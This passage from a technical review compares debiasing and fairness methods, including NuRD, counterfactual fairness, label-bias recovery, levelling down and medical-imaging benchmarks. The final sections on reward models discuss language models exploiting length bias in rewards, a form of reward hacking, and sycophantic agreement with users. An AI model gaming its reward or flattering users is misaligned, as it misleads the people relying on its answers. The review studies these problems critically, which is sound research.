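The penalty is stricter than the theory requires because training can get stuck at a useless solution under the weaker condition. In balanced data, (R, Y) is independent of B exactly when R ⊥ B | Y, so in practice NuRD combines balancing with the conditional constraint. This explains why the same combination helped Schrouff and colleagues with entangled noise.

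The stricter condition can discard useful information. Puli and colleagues construct a case where a feature matches the label 90% of the time when B is negative and 50% of the time otherwise. The best classifier is confident in the first case and gives each label a 50% probability in the second, so its output depends on B. The weaker condition permits this classifier, but the penalty does not.

The method estimates P(Y | B) with a network, so B can be a whole region of an image. Puli and colleagues used the border as B for bird pictures and chest X-rays. Cropping the border off did not help, as models trained in the ordinary way on the cropped images scored only 65% on birds and 39% on X-rays when the link reversed. The background and the scanner also affect the centre of the image.

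The penalty's weight still needs careful tuning, since some runs on Waterbirds ended near 50% accuracy when it was 5 instead of 1. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) also warns that statistical constraints may not produce models that do well when the distribution shifts. However, Puli and colleagues did not need a validation set from deployment, because they chose their models on reweighted held-out training data.

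### What balancing costs when the link persists

Balancing trains a classifier for data in which B and Y are independent. If the link remains at deployment, the classifier loses the information B carries about Y, as it does under a constraint. In Schrouff and colleagues' results on coloured noise, the network trained on linked data scored 93.7% on data with the link, and the balanced network scored 87.1% on balanced data. If the balanced network's error is the same at every strength of the link, as the theory predicts, it would score 6.6 points lower than the other network where the link keeps its full strength.

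Puli and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. In all three of their image tasks, B matches the label about 90% of the time in training. The table compares unconstrained training with the reweighting version of NuRD, on held-out data with the same link and on test data where the link is reversed:

| Task | Unconstrained, same link | NuRD, same link | Unconstrained, reversed link | NuRD, reversed link |
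|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia in X-rays | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% |

NuRD is 6 to 15 points less accurate than unconstrained training while the link holds, and 17 to 65 points more accurate when it reverses. If these were the only two possibilities, unconstrained training would have the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of the link holding were above 81% for the digits, 74% for the birds and 63% for the X-rays.

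## What if the bias variable affects the label itself, or the labels are wrong?

The bias model of Reimers and colleagues doesn't cover software that predicts absence from work, because sex influences absence at deployment as well as in training. A designer who wants to remove the bias therefore has to say what that means. It could mean predicting absence without using sex, giving men and women equal predictions, or ignoring only the effect of pregnancy.

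Suppose a hospital employs equal numbers of men and women. Ward staff miss nine days a year on average and office staff miss five. The wards employ 60% of the women and 20% of the men. Pregnancy adds 20 days for 5% of the women in each job, an average of one day per woman. The software knows each person's job and sex but not who will become pregnant. The last column of the table is the average squared difference, in days, from the best prediction.

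| Rule | Woman, ward | Woman, office | Man, ward | Man, office | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Sex deleted from the inputs | 9.75 | 5.33 | 9.75 | 5.33 | 0.21 |
| Equal averages for men and women | 8.7 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 1.69 |
| Pregnancy ignored | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Everything that sex influences ignored | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.89 |

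Deleting sex reduces accuracy the least, but it does not remove the effect of pregnancy. Because most ward staff are women, the job partly stands in for pregnancy, and the predicted difference between the jobs grows from 4 days to 4.42. Men on the wards then get a higher prediction because their colleagues may become pregnant.

Equal predictions correspond to the marginal constraint, which requires men's and women's predictions to have the same distribution, not just the same average, so it raises the error by at least 1.69. Even to equalize the averages, the software must use sex, predicting 1.6 days more for a man than for a woman in the same job.

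An engineer can ignore only pregnancy by fitting the model with sex as an input and then predicting absence as if every employee were a man. This underestimates women's absence by a day on average. If the hospital needs the right total to plan cover, it can add half a day to everyone's prediction, which also halves the extra error.

The conditional constraint does not match this aim, because it compares men and women with the same recorded absence, and that record includes days lost to pregnancy. Software that predicted every absence exactly, including those due to pregnancy, would satisfy the constraint.

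### Counterfactual fairness

The last row of the table follows from counterfactual fairness, which is counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute such as sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, work out in three steps what the prediction would have been if the person had belonged to a different group:

1. Infer the person's background variables, which B does not influence, from what is known about the person.
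2. Set B to the other value in the causal model.
3. Recompute the variables that depend on B, and then the prediction.

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that B does not influence. In the hospital, sex influences which job a person has, so the predictor has no variables left to use and gives everyone the same prediction.

One of their examples shows how deleting B can increase bias. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that deletes race and prices by colour overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the weight on race subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race. The marginal constraint discussed earlier also produced a negative weight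 on B, but there it harmed a signal that B had not contaminated.

Kusner and colleagues tested the definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influence all of these scores, so they had to infer background variables first.

| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
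| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge of the student | 0.929 |
| Parts of the scores that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors have 5% to 6% more error than the full one. They are fair only if the assumed causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues concede that no experiment can fully confirm such a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

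### Fair and unfair paths

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of B as unfair, even though some effects are acceptable. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam consider this effect of gender to be fair. Their definition requires only that the decision would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different along the unfair paths of the causal graph. If every path counts as unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

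Their method corrects the affected variables instead of discarding them. Suppose the hospital also uses the number of days each person was absent last year, which pregnancy raised by an average of one day among women. Dropping this variable would lose information about each person's health. In the linear version of the method, the engineer subtracts one day from each woman's record and keeps the rest. This removes the average effect, but a woman who missed 20 days because of a pregnancy still has 19 of them on her record. Removing those requires a model that includes pregnancy itself. Simple regression also cannot estimate some effects, for instance when an unobserved variable influences both an intermediate variable and the outcome.

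The data do not show which paths are fair. If women at the hospital chose ward work freely, the 1.6 days of extra absence that come from their jobs may be a fair basis for prediction. If managers steered women to the wards, the hospital created that difference. The absence records could be identical in both cases. Deciding which paths are fair is therefore an ethical choice, as Jones and Glocker note.

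The strongest case for keeping B comes from medicine, where B can affect the label, as age does for Alzheimer's disease. *SPARC* (2024) notes that some diseases occur mostly in one sex. A model that can't use sex then underestimates the risk for one sex and overestimates it for the other, which benefits neither.

The case against B is strongest when the link comes from past injustice. Kusner and colleagues describe a person who cannot repay a loan because a prejudiced employer refused to hire them. The default is real, and race will keep predicting default as long as employers discriminate. A lender that ignores this path will predict less accurately. The argument for ignoring it is that the applicant should not be penalized for the employer's prejudice, and that argument does not depend on accuracy.

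### When the recorded label is wrong

The label is correct in these examples, but labels are often records made by people who may be biased. Kusner and colleagues mention arrests as a label for crime. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so many people with no arrest have committed crimes that nobody recorded.

Wrong labels weaken the claim that constraints can only reduce accuracy. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) starts from the usual argument that the most accurate classifier may violate a fairness constraint, but accuracy in that argument is measured against the recorded labels. The futility result also concerns only information about the recorded label, so a constraint could still improve accuracy on the true label.

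Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, measured classifiers' accuracy against both biased and true labels. True labels are rarely available, so they took the COMPAS data on reoffending, treated the recorded labels as true and corrupted them with a simulated bias against one group. They also selected the data so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. Fairer classifiers were often less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than an unconstrained classifier when scored against the true ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

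With the difference in rates between the groups left in place, constraints lowered accuracy when label corruption was low and raised it only when corruption was high enough. The main result therefore relies on a strong assumption that the groups' true rates are equal.

*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that looked better on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the unbiased labels.

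### How a constraint can recover the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that the equal opportunity constraint can sometimes undo the corruption completely. This constraint requires a classifier to accept the same share of the recorded positives in both groups.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 800 from a majority and 200 from a minority. In both groups, half of the applications are strong. Of the people with strong applications, 80% are suitable for the job, compared with 20% of those with weak applications. The assessors who label the training data mark every suitable majority applicant as suitable, but they mark half of the suitable minority applicants as unsuitable.

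| Applicants | Number | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, strong application | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Majority, weak application | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Minority, strong application | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Minority, weak application | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Most minority applicants with strong applications are now labeled "unsuitable", so a classifier trained without constraints learns to reject every minority applicant. The next table compares that rule with the rules that best match the recorded labels under two constraints.

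| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79% | 74% |
| Best under equal opportunity | 77% | 80% |
| Best under equalized odds | 69% | 72% |

Under equal opportunity, the best rule accepts every strong application and no weak one, which is also the best rule for the true labels. The proof has three steps:

1. The right rule satisfies the constraint on the recorded data. The assessors missed the same fraction of suitable people among strong and weak applications, so the rule accepts 40 of the 50 recorded positives in the minority, or 80%, just as it accepts 320 of 400 in the majority.
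2. Any other rule that satisfies the constraint can be changed, without raising its recorded error, into one that departs from the right rule in the same direction and by the same amount in both groups.
3. Recorded error changes linearly with the size of that departure. The best rule is therefore the right one, "accept everyone" or "reject everyone".

If the assessors' mistakes are the only corruption, the right rule wins when

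(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is the minority's share of the population, η is how often the right rule disagrees with the true label, and ν is the share of suitable minority applicants recorded as unsuitable. The first term reflects what rejecting the majority's strong applications would cost, and the second reflects the recorded cost or benefit of rejecting the minority's. In the example r = 0.2, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, so the left side is 0.44. It stays positive until the minority makes up 75% of the applicants.

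The full theorem also covers data missing some of the minority's positive or negative cases. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the theorem to other data distributions and to classifiers that may leave some cases unclassified. They still assume that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true data.

### Which constraint recovers it, and when

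Equalized odds, the conditional constraint, excludes the right rule in this example. That rule accepts 20% of the majority's recorded negatives but 40% of the minority's, because many of the minority's recorded negatives are suitable people with strong applications.

The marginal constraint recovers the right rule in the example, since that rule accepts half of each group whatever the assessors write. Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails under this kind of labelling bias too, but their counterexample concerns missing cases. If half of the minority's positives are missing from the data, the right rule no longer accepts equal shares of the two groups. Joint balancing also recovers the right rule in the example, because it gives the minority's recorded positives more weight. But it is not a general remedy, since *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments of Wick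 and colleagues, reports that reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias.

Recovery with equal opportunity depends on two assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The groups are alike.** If only 30% of the minority's applications were strong, the right rule would accept 63% of the suitable minority applicants and 80% of the suitable majority ones. It would violate the constraint even with perfect labels.
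- **The mistakes are spread evenly.** If the assessors overlooked 50 suitable minority applicants, all with strong applications, the right rule would accept only 60% of the minority's recorded positives.

The second assumption matters for arrests. Kusner and colleagues write that equal opportunity will not remedy unequal policing, whereas Blum and Stangl argue for assuming that groups are alike by citing crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at different rates. The theorem may apply if police overlook the same fraction of offenders throughout a group, but it does not apply if that fraction depends on the neighbourhood and the classifier uses the neighbourhood.

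The recorded data cannot show whether the labels are wrong. The same records would arise if the assessors were right and fewer minority applicants were suitable. The unconstrained rule would then be best, and equal opportunity would lower accuracy by two points instead of raising it by six. On accuracy alone, the constraint is worth imposing if the chance that the assessors were biased in the assumed way is above 25%.

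*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped positive labels in disadvantaged groups and found that this harmed fairness much more than having few examples from those groups. Even when the label bias was weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave fairer results than including it. Jones and Glocker report that, on medical images, the harm from biased labels depends on how easily a network can identify the group.

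A designer who knows how the labels went wrong can model the errors directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this for CelebA, where annotators often disagree on whether a mouth is slightly open. Training on cleaned labels raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.18%. Modelling the errors as dependent on smiling, blur and high cheekbones achieved part of that gain without cleaned labels. This approach also needs an assumption about the source of the errors, but makes it explicit.

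### Levelling down

The rule under equalized odds also makes mistakes on the majority's applications that help nobody in the minority. It treats the minority exactly as the right rule does, but it rejects 7% of the majority's strong applications and accepts 27% of the weak ones. These mistakes serve only to raise the majority's recorded false-positive rate to 40%, so that it matches the minority's.

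Most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, and a method can close that gap by making the better-off group worse off. In cancer screening, that could mean missing more cancers in one group until the detection rates are equal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that such harm is rarely justified and defeats the aim of improving life for disadvantaged groups.

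It can also happen outside benchmarks. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the group differences measured under the settlement. The system also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

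Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A designer might require the classifier to accept at least 80% of the recorded positives in each group and otherwise maximise accuracy. In the hiring example, this gives the right rule without changing decisions for the majority. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, offers such constraints and can combine them with a parity constraint. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) similarly proposes capping each group's level of complaints about a ranking system, so that the system cannot close the gap by raising the lower level.

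Minimum rates also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose the minimum. In the hiring example, the best rule with a minimum of 40% accepts only half of the minority's strong applications. With a minimum of 90%, it has to accept half of the weak applications in both groups.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies in defence of parity that parity criteria are not meant as a full theory of justice. Every real system falls short of the ideal distribution, and parity tests whether the shortfall lands mostly on one group. Suppose a medicine reaches 95% of the people who need it, and the other 5% all belong to the same group. That group still has a complaint, despite the high total. Requiring a minimum rate for every group can also miss such a pattern, since a 90% minimum allows one group to reach 100% while another stays at 90%.

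The paper concedes that enforcing parity still risks levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by harming the better-off one. Parity is safer as a test than as a training target, because a test can reveal a gap without rewarding the classifier for closing it that way.

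## What have tests on medical images and on reward models shown?

Medical images are a hard case for debiasing methods because a patient's age or sex can be evidence of disease in one task and a shortcut in another. Length poses the same difficulty for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. People often prefer longer answers, partly because they look thorough and partly because they contain more information. In both fields, a constraint can remove useful information along with the bias, so a good test must be able to detect that loss.

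### Injecting bias into medical images

Alongside their futility result, Jones and colleagues reported 660 training runs on medical images. They used two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin photographs and one of retinal photographs. The label was whether the patient had any disease, and the bias variable was age, sex, race or skin type. This gave eleven pairs of dataset and bias variable, each with two groups.

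They treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each. Every version alters half of the ill patients in one group, such as women or patients over 60:

- **Presentation.** The researchers blurred these patients' images.
- **Prevalence.** They removed these patients from the dataset.
- **Annotation.** They relabelled these patients as healthy. Jones and Glocker give a realistic cause of such errors, which is software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and works less well in one language than in another.

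On each version they trained an unconstrained network, the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues, which enforces the marginal constraint, and a method that enforces the conditional one. They chose penalty weights at which the adversary could identify a patient's group no better than by always naming the larger group, so the constraints did take effect. Both constraints gave the same pattern:

| Training data | Test data | Constrained networks compared with unconstrained ones |
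|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | equally or less accurate for both groups, in all eleven pairs |
| Some images blurred | Original | more accurate for the altered group if images clearly reveal the group |
| Some ill patients removed | Original | little benefit |
| Some ill patients relabelled | Original | little benefit |

In the training data for the second row, only ill patients from one group have blurred images, so blur predicts disease and a sharp image from that group suggests health. All the test images are sharp, so a network that relies on blur misses ill patients in that group. A representation that hides the group must also hide the blur, which explains the gain.

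Removing patients does less damage because it only halves the odds of disease in one group. Even a network that recognises the group perfectly changes its prediction only for patients whose true probability of disease is between 50% and 67%, so the constraint has few errors to correct.

The last row is harder to explain. Relabelling half of the ill patients in the group as healthy halves the recorded probability of disease, so a network that recognises the group should call nearly everyone in it healthy. Hiding the group from the network should therefore help a great deal, but neither constraint brought much benefit. Wrong labels would explain this for the conditional constraint, which compares patients with the same recorded label, but not for the marginal constraint, which does not use the labels.

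None of these runs tested a network on data that contained the injected bias. In the first row, training and test data have the same distribution, but the researchers regard those data as unbiased. The result therefore shows that a constraint can reduce accuracy when there is nothing to correct, but not how a constraint affects accuracy when an injected link persists. The original datasets probably contain natural links too, and part of the drop may occur because the network can no longer use them, but the test cannot separate that effect from ordinary training difficulties.

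### How clearly an image reveals the group

The effect of a constraint depended strongly on subgroup separability, which is how easily a network can tell from the image which group a patient belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured separability as the AUC of networks trained to predict the group. The table also lists the number of images in each dataset, as reported in *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), the benchmark they adapted the data from.

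| Dataset | Images | Bias variable | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina) | 420 | sex | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 9,948 | sex | 0.723 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 9,948 | age | 0.803 |
| PAPILA (retina) | 420 | age | 0.812 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 16,012 | skin type | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 222,793 | age | 0.920 |
| MIMIC (chest X-ray) | 370,955 | age | 0.930 |
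| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 222,793 | race | 0.936 |
| MIMIC (chest X-ray) | 370,955 | race | 0.951 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 222,793 | sex | 0.980 |
| MIMIC (chest X-ray) | 370,955 | sex | 0.986 |

Separability matters because a network's estimate is a mixture of what it has learned about each group:

P(Y | X) = Σ_b P(Y | X, B = b) · P(B = b | X).

Suppose two groups are equally large, and in both, 60% of patients with a certain kind of image are ill. In one group, a quarter of the ill patients were wrongly labelled healthy, so only 45% are recorded as ill. A network trained on these labels flags patients whose estimated probability of disease is above 50%. If the image reveals the group, the network estimates 45% for the mislabelled group and 60% for the other, so it misses the ill patients in the mislabelled group. If the image doesn't reveal the group, the network estimates 52.5% for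 everyone and flags both groups.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker ran this experiment by relabelling a random 25% of the ill patients in one group of each dataset as healthy. They trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them against the original labels. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy and the other group was mostly unaffected, except when the groups were men and women in MIMIC, where both lost accuracy. The researchers think the network had learned to diagnose men and women separately there, which left it fewer examples of each.

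They then froze the networks and retrained the last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on the wrong labels encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two.

Low separability also makes bias harder to notice. If a network cannot tell the groups apart, wrong labels in one group reduce accuracy equally in both, so comparing the groups shows no gap.

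In the later experiments with constraints, the benefit rose with separability, meaning how clearly the images revealed the group. At high separability, the marginal constraint improved accuracy for the altered group and barely changed it for the other group. At low separability, it substantially reduced accuracy for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that disease features and group features are more tightly entangled at low separability, so removing one damages the other.

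Dataset size is a rival explanation. Every pair with an AUC below 0.9 comes from a dataset of at most about 16,000 images, and every pair above 0.9 comes from one with more than 220,000. An adversary makes training less stable, which may matter more with 420 images than with 370,955. The researchers also used the same penalty weight for every dataset, so it may have been too high for the small ones. Repeating the test on small random samples of the X-rays would help decide between these explanations.

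### Benchmarks in which natural links persist

Zong and colleagues compared unconstrained training with ten debiasing methods on test data that kept the natural links of the training data. Five of the methods try to remove the bias variable from the representation. The researchers trained more than 7,000 networks on ten datasets, ranked the methods on each dataset and bias variable, and tested whether the average ranks differed.

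No method did significantly better than unconstrained training on overall AUC, on AUC in the worst group or on the gap between groups. The same was true for networks tested on X-rays from another hospital or on brain scans from a different type of scanner. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and does not use the bias variable, ranked best on overall and worst-group AUC. Because the test compares eleven methods at once, it may miss small advantages, but it does not support the claim that any of these methods works in general.

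A simpler change did significantly improve AUC in the worst group. Zong and colleagues chose among unconstrained networks by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC, and overall AUC did not fall significantly.

AUC within each group cannot show whether a classifier has lost a legitimate difference in base rates between groups. Suppose a disease affects 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. A classifier that stops using this difference can still rank patients just as well within each age group, so the AUC for each group stays the same. Only the overall AUC falls, because it also compares older patients with younger ones. Two of the benchmark's three main measures therefore cannot detect this loss.

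Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used a wider range of measures. They predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, using health records instead of images. Some of the links in these data are clearly useful, such as the one between age and death in hospital. At Stanford's hospitals, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died during their stay, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89.

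Researchers tested six penalties at ten strengths on 25 combinations of database, outcome and bias variable. Each penalty targeted demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity, and compared either whole distributions of scores or only their averages. Performance within the groups got worse in nearly every case. With few exceptions, it fell steadily as the equalized odds and equal opportunity penalties were strengthened. The effect of the demographic parity penalties varied more and was sometimes small.

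In the worked example with shape and fur, the marginal constraint reduced performance more than the conditional one. The order is probably different here because of what the researchers measured. Their networks received age, sex and race as inputs, so a network could meet the marginal constraint largely by lowering every score in a high-risk group. This does not change how patients are ranked within the group, so the group's AUC stays the same.

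The conditional constraint on scores instead requires the classifier to separate ill from healthy patients equally well in every group. Without a penalty, the AUC for predicting readmission at Stanford was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. If training cannot raise the lowest figure, it can meet the constraint only by lowering the others, which is called levelling down.

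In one exception, a marginal penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. They made up only 7,813 of nearly 200,000 patients, so the penalty may have helped the network apply what it had learned from larger groups. In another, a penalty for equal opportunity between men and women, at its highest weight, increased the violation it was meant to reduce from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Pfohl and colleagues also checked whether predicted risks matched the observed rates, a property called calibration. Checking calibration can detect when a model has lost a difference in base rates between groups, and the conditional penalties generally made calibration worse. The study could therefore show that the penalties had removed information, but not whether that information was legitimate, because the records do not show why one group has worse outcomes than another.

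### Does a network stay fair at another hospital?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often the network called ill patients healthy. Without debiasing, this gap reached 30 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults.

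On test images from the same hospital, several debiasing methods closed the gap with little loss of AUC. This looks more favourable than the results of Zong and colleagues' benchmark, but the two studies measured different gaps. A network can equalise missed diagnoses across groups by raising one group's scores, which leaves the AUC within each group unchanged.

The fairer networks were worse in other ways. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no disease, networks with a smaller gap between groups in missed diagnoses tended to have a larger gap in how well predicted risks matched the true rates (the correlation was −0.85 for age). Precision and the F1 score also fell. Comparing only AUC and fairness would not have shown these signs of lost information.

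Fairness in Boston was also a poor predictor of fairness elsewhere. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two for 16 combinations of diagnosis and bias variable. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the bias variable, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with sex and race combined. It was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more. A designer who picks the network that is fairest at one hospital may therefore pick one that is less fair than others at the next hospital.

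Choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about the bias variable gave smaller gaps at the new sites, on average over 42 test settings, than choosing the network that had been fairest in Boston. Among the training methods, an adversary that enforces the marginal constraint gave the smallest average gap. These results are some of the best evidence for hiding the bias variable when nobody knows how the data will change.

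The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The smallest is below 10⁻¹¹⁶, but a test of this kind could not produce a value that small from 42 settings. Yang and colleagues appear to have treated 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations. The comparison is also weak evidence about lost information. Networks qualified if their overall AUC in Boston was close to that of the best unconstrained network, and were then judged only on the gap between groups. A network can have a smaller gap even if it misses more ill patients in both groups.

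### Length as a bias variable in reward models

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score f(X), where X is the prompt together with the answer, and training fits the scores to the recorded choices:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(X₂) − f(X₁))).

Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This changes the problem because the language model adapts to the reward, whereas a diagnostic classifier does not affect which patients arrive. If length raises the score even slightly, the model's answers tend to become longer, including where the extra length adds nothing.

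Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to prevent this with a penalty based on the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues. If B is length, they sort the answers into M bins from short to long and compare the distribution of scores in every pair of bins:

total loss = preference loss + λ · Σ_{m, m′} MMD(f(X) in bin m, f(X) in bin m′).

This is the marginal constraint, derived from a causal graph. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which approximates the conditional constraint.

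In their graph, length can influence people's choices directly, but the part of an answer that length does not affect is independent of length. That independence is doubtful for real answers. Being complete often makes an explanation longer, so length and quality are linked before anyone expresses a preference.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and long answers average 0.7 while short ones average 0.4. A reward equal to quality violates the marginal constraint because these averages differ. Subtracting 0.3 from the score of every long answer would equalise them. But if adding detail turned a short answer into a long one and improved its quality by 0.2, the long version would score 0.1 less than the short one, so the language model would learn to leave the detail out.

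The conditional version reduces this problem but does not remove it. "Preferred" means only that an answer was better than one alternative, so long preferred answers may still be better on average than short preferred ones. A reward model could also satisfy the penalty while remaining biased towards length. The preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Raising the scores for prompts that call for short answers could therefore make scores look independent of length, while the model still gave a higher score to the longer of two answers to any given prompt.

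In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 60 language models with different versions of their invariance penalty and compared them with 56 models trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a direct penalty on length. They measured how often each model's answers beat the starting model's and plotted this win rate against length. Both versions of the invariance penalty gave a better trade-off between win rate and length than the direct penalty.

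This test can detect some loss of legitimate information, because an answer that leaves out useful detail should win less often. But a judge that favors long answers regardless of content would make the loss look larger than it is, and a judge that penalizes them would hide it.

The researchers also used reward models to rank 50 answers to each prompt. With a heavier penalty, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but a reward model that had become biased against long answers would produce the same result.

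### Sycophancy when the user is right

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Wang and colleagues tested it with prompts in which the user asks a question, suggests an answer and admits to being unsure. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training, they drew 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the sentence:

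| Reward model | Prompts with the sentence in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Because all 50 answers must contain the sentence, a small change in how often each answer contains it can produce a large drop in these figures. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the sentence, the figures would correspond to chances of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. The actual change may be bigger, because prompts probably differ, but the published percentages do not show how often a typical answer contained the sentence.

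A more basic problem is that the user's suggestion is correct in all of these prompts, so a model that stops saying "Yes, you are right" has not become more honest. The researchers did not report whether the answers were correct, and a model that had learned to disagree with users who are right would get an excellent score. Including prompts with wrong suggestions would fix this, since a good model should agree only when the suggestion is correct.

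### When the bias falls along with accuracy

A third experiment did measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues selected reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon so that every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food or music. They then trained language models to say whether a review was positive. The table shows two sets of results for reviews that mention the concept. Bias is positive if the concept makes the model more likely to answer "positive", and zero is best.

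| Reward model | Yelp, price: accuracy | Yelp, price: bias | IMDB, music: accuracy | IMDB, music: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.5% | 18.9 | 74.0% | 13.5 |
| Marginal penalty | 98.4% | 6.9 | 88.4% | 9.5 |
| Conditional penalty | 99.0% | 0.5 | 55.7% | 2.9 |

On Yelp, the conditional penalty removed nearly all of the bias and raised accuracy. On IMDB it also had the lowest bias, but accuracy fell by 18 points. Accuracy also fell for the two other IMDB concepts, to between 54% and 61%. A model that guesses has no bias, so the bias on IMDB may have fallen partly because the model learned less about sentiment. The sycophancy test results did not include accuracy, so they can't show whether the same thing happened there.

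Which penalty worked better also depended on the task. The conditional one did best on sycophancy, while the marginal one was far more accurate on IMDB. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, where lower scores are better, the average score was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. But the conditional penalty raised the gender score from 0.181 to 0.264 when a name was the only clue to a person's gender.

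### Separating length from content

Other methods divide the reward model into parts instead of penalising its scores. In ODIN, which Wang and colleagues describe, the reward model has two output layers, one meant to capture length and the other content quality. Developers use only the quality layer to train the language model. Wang and colleagues did not include ODIN in their length experiment, so the experiment does not show whether ODIN or the penalty works better. ODIN has the same difficulty as the penalty when a feature, such as a worked step, makes an answer both longer and better, because it has to assign that feature to one layer or the other.

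*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) develops this idea with a reward model called CausalRM, which separates its representation into causal and non-causal features. In a test on mathematical problems, the researchers grouped preferred answers by length and averaged the reward in each group. The averages barely changed with length (standard deviation 0.03).

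This test is fairer for looking only at preferred answers. If the preferred solutions are all correct, a long one deserves about the same reward as a short one, so a good reward model should produce a flat line. But a reward model that gave every answer the same score would also produce a flat line, with a standard deviation of zero. The figure of 0.03 therefore means little without the difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions.

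Mathematics is also a favourable case, because correctness does not depend on how much the answer says. When a request is to explain a disease or compare two laws, a more complete answer is usually longer, and preferred answers of different lengths differ in quality. A flat line for these requests would suggest that the reward model had stopped rewarding completeness. For sycophancy, the same paper also compares performance with a reward model trained on unaltered data, which comes closer to testing whether information was lost.

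### The test that neither field has run

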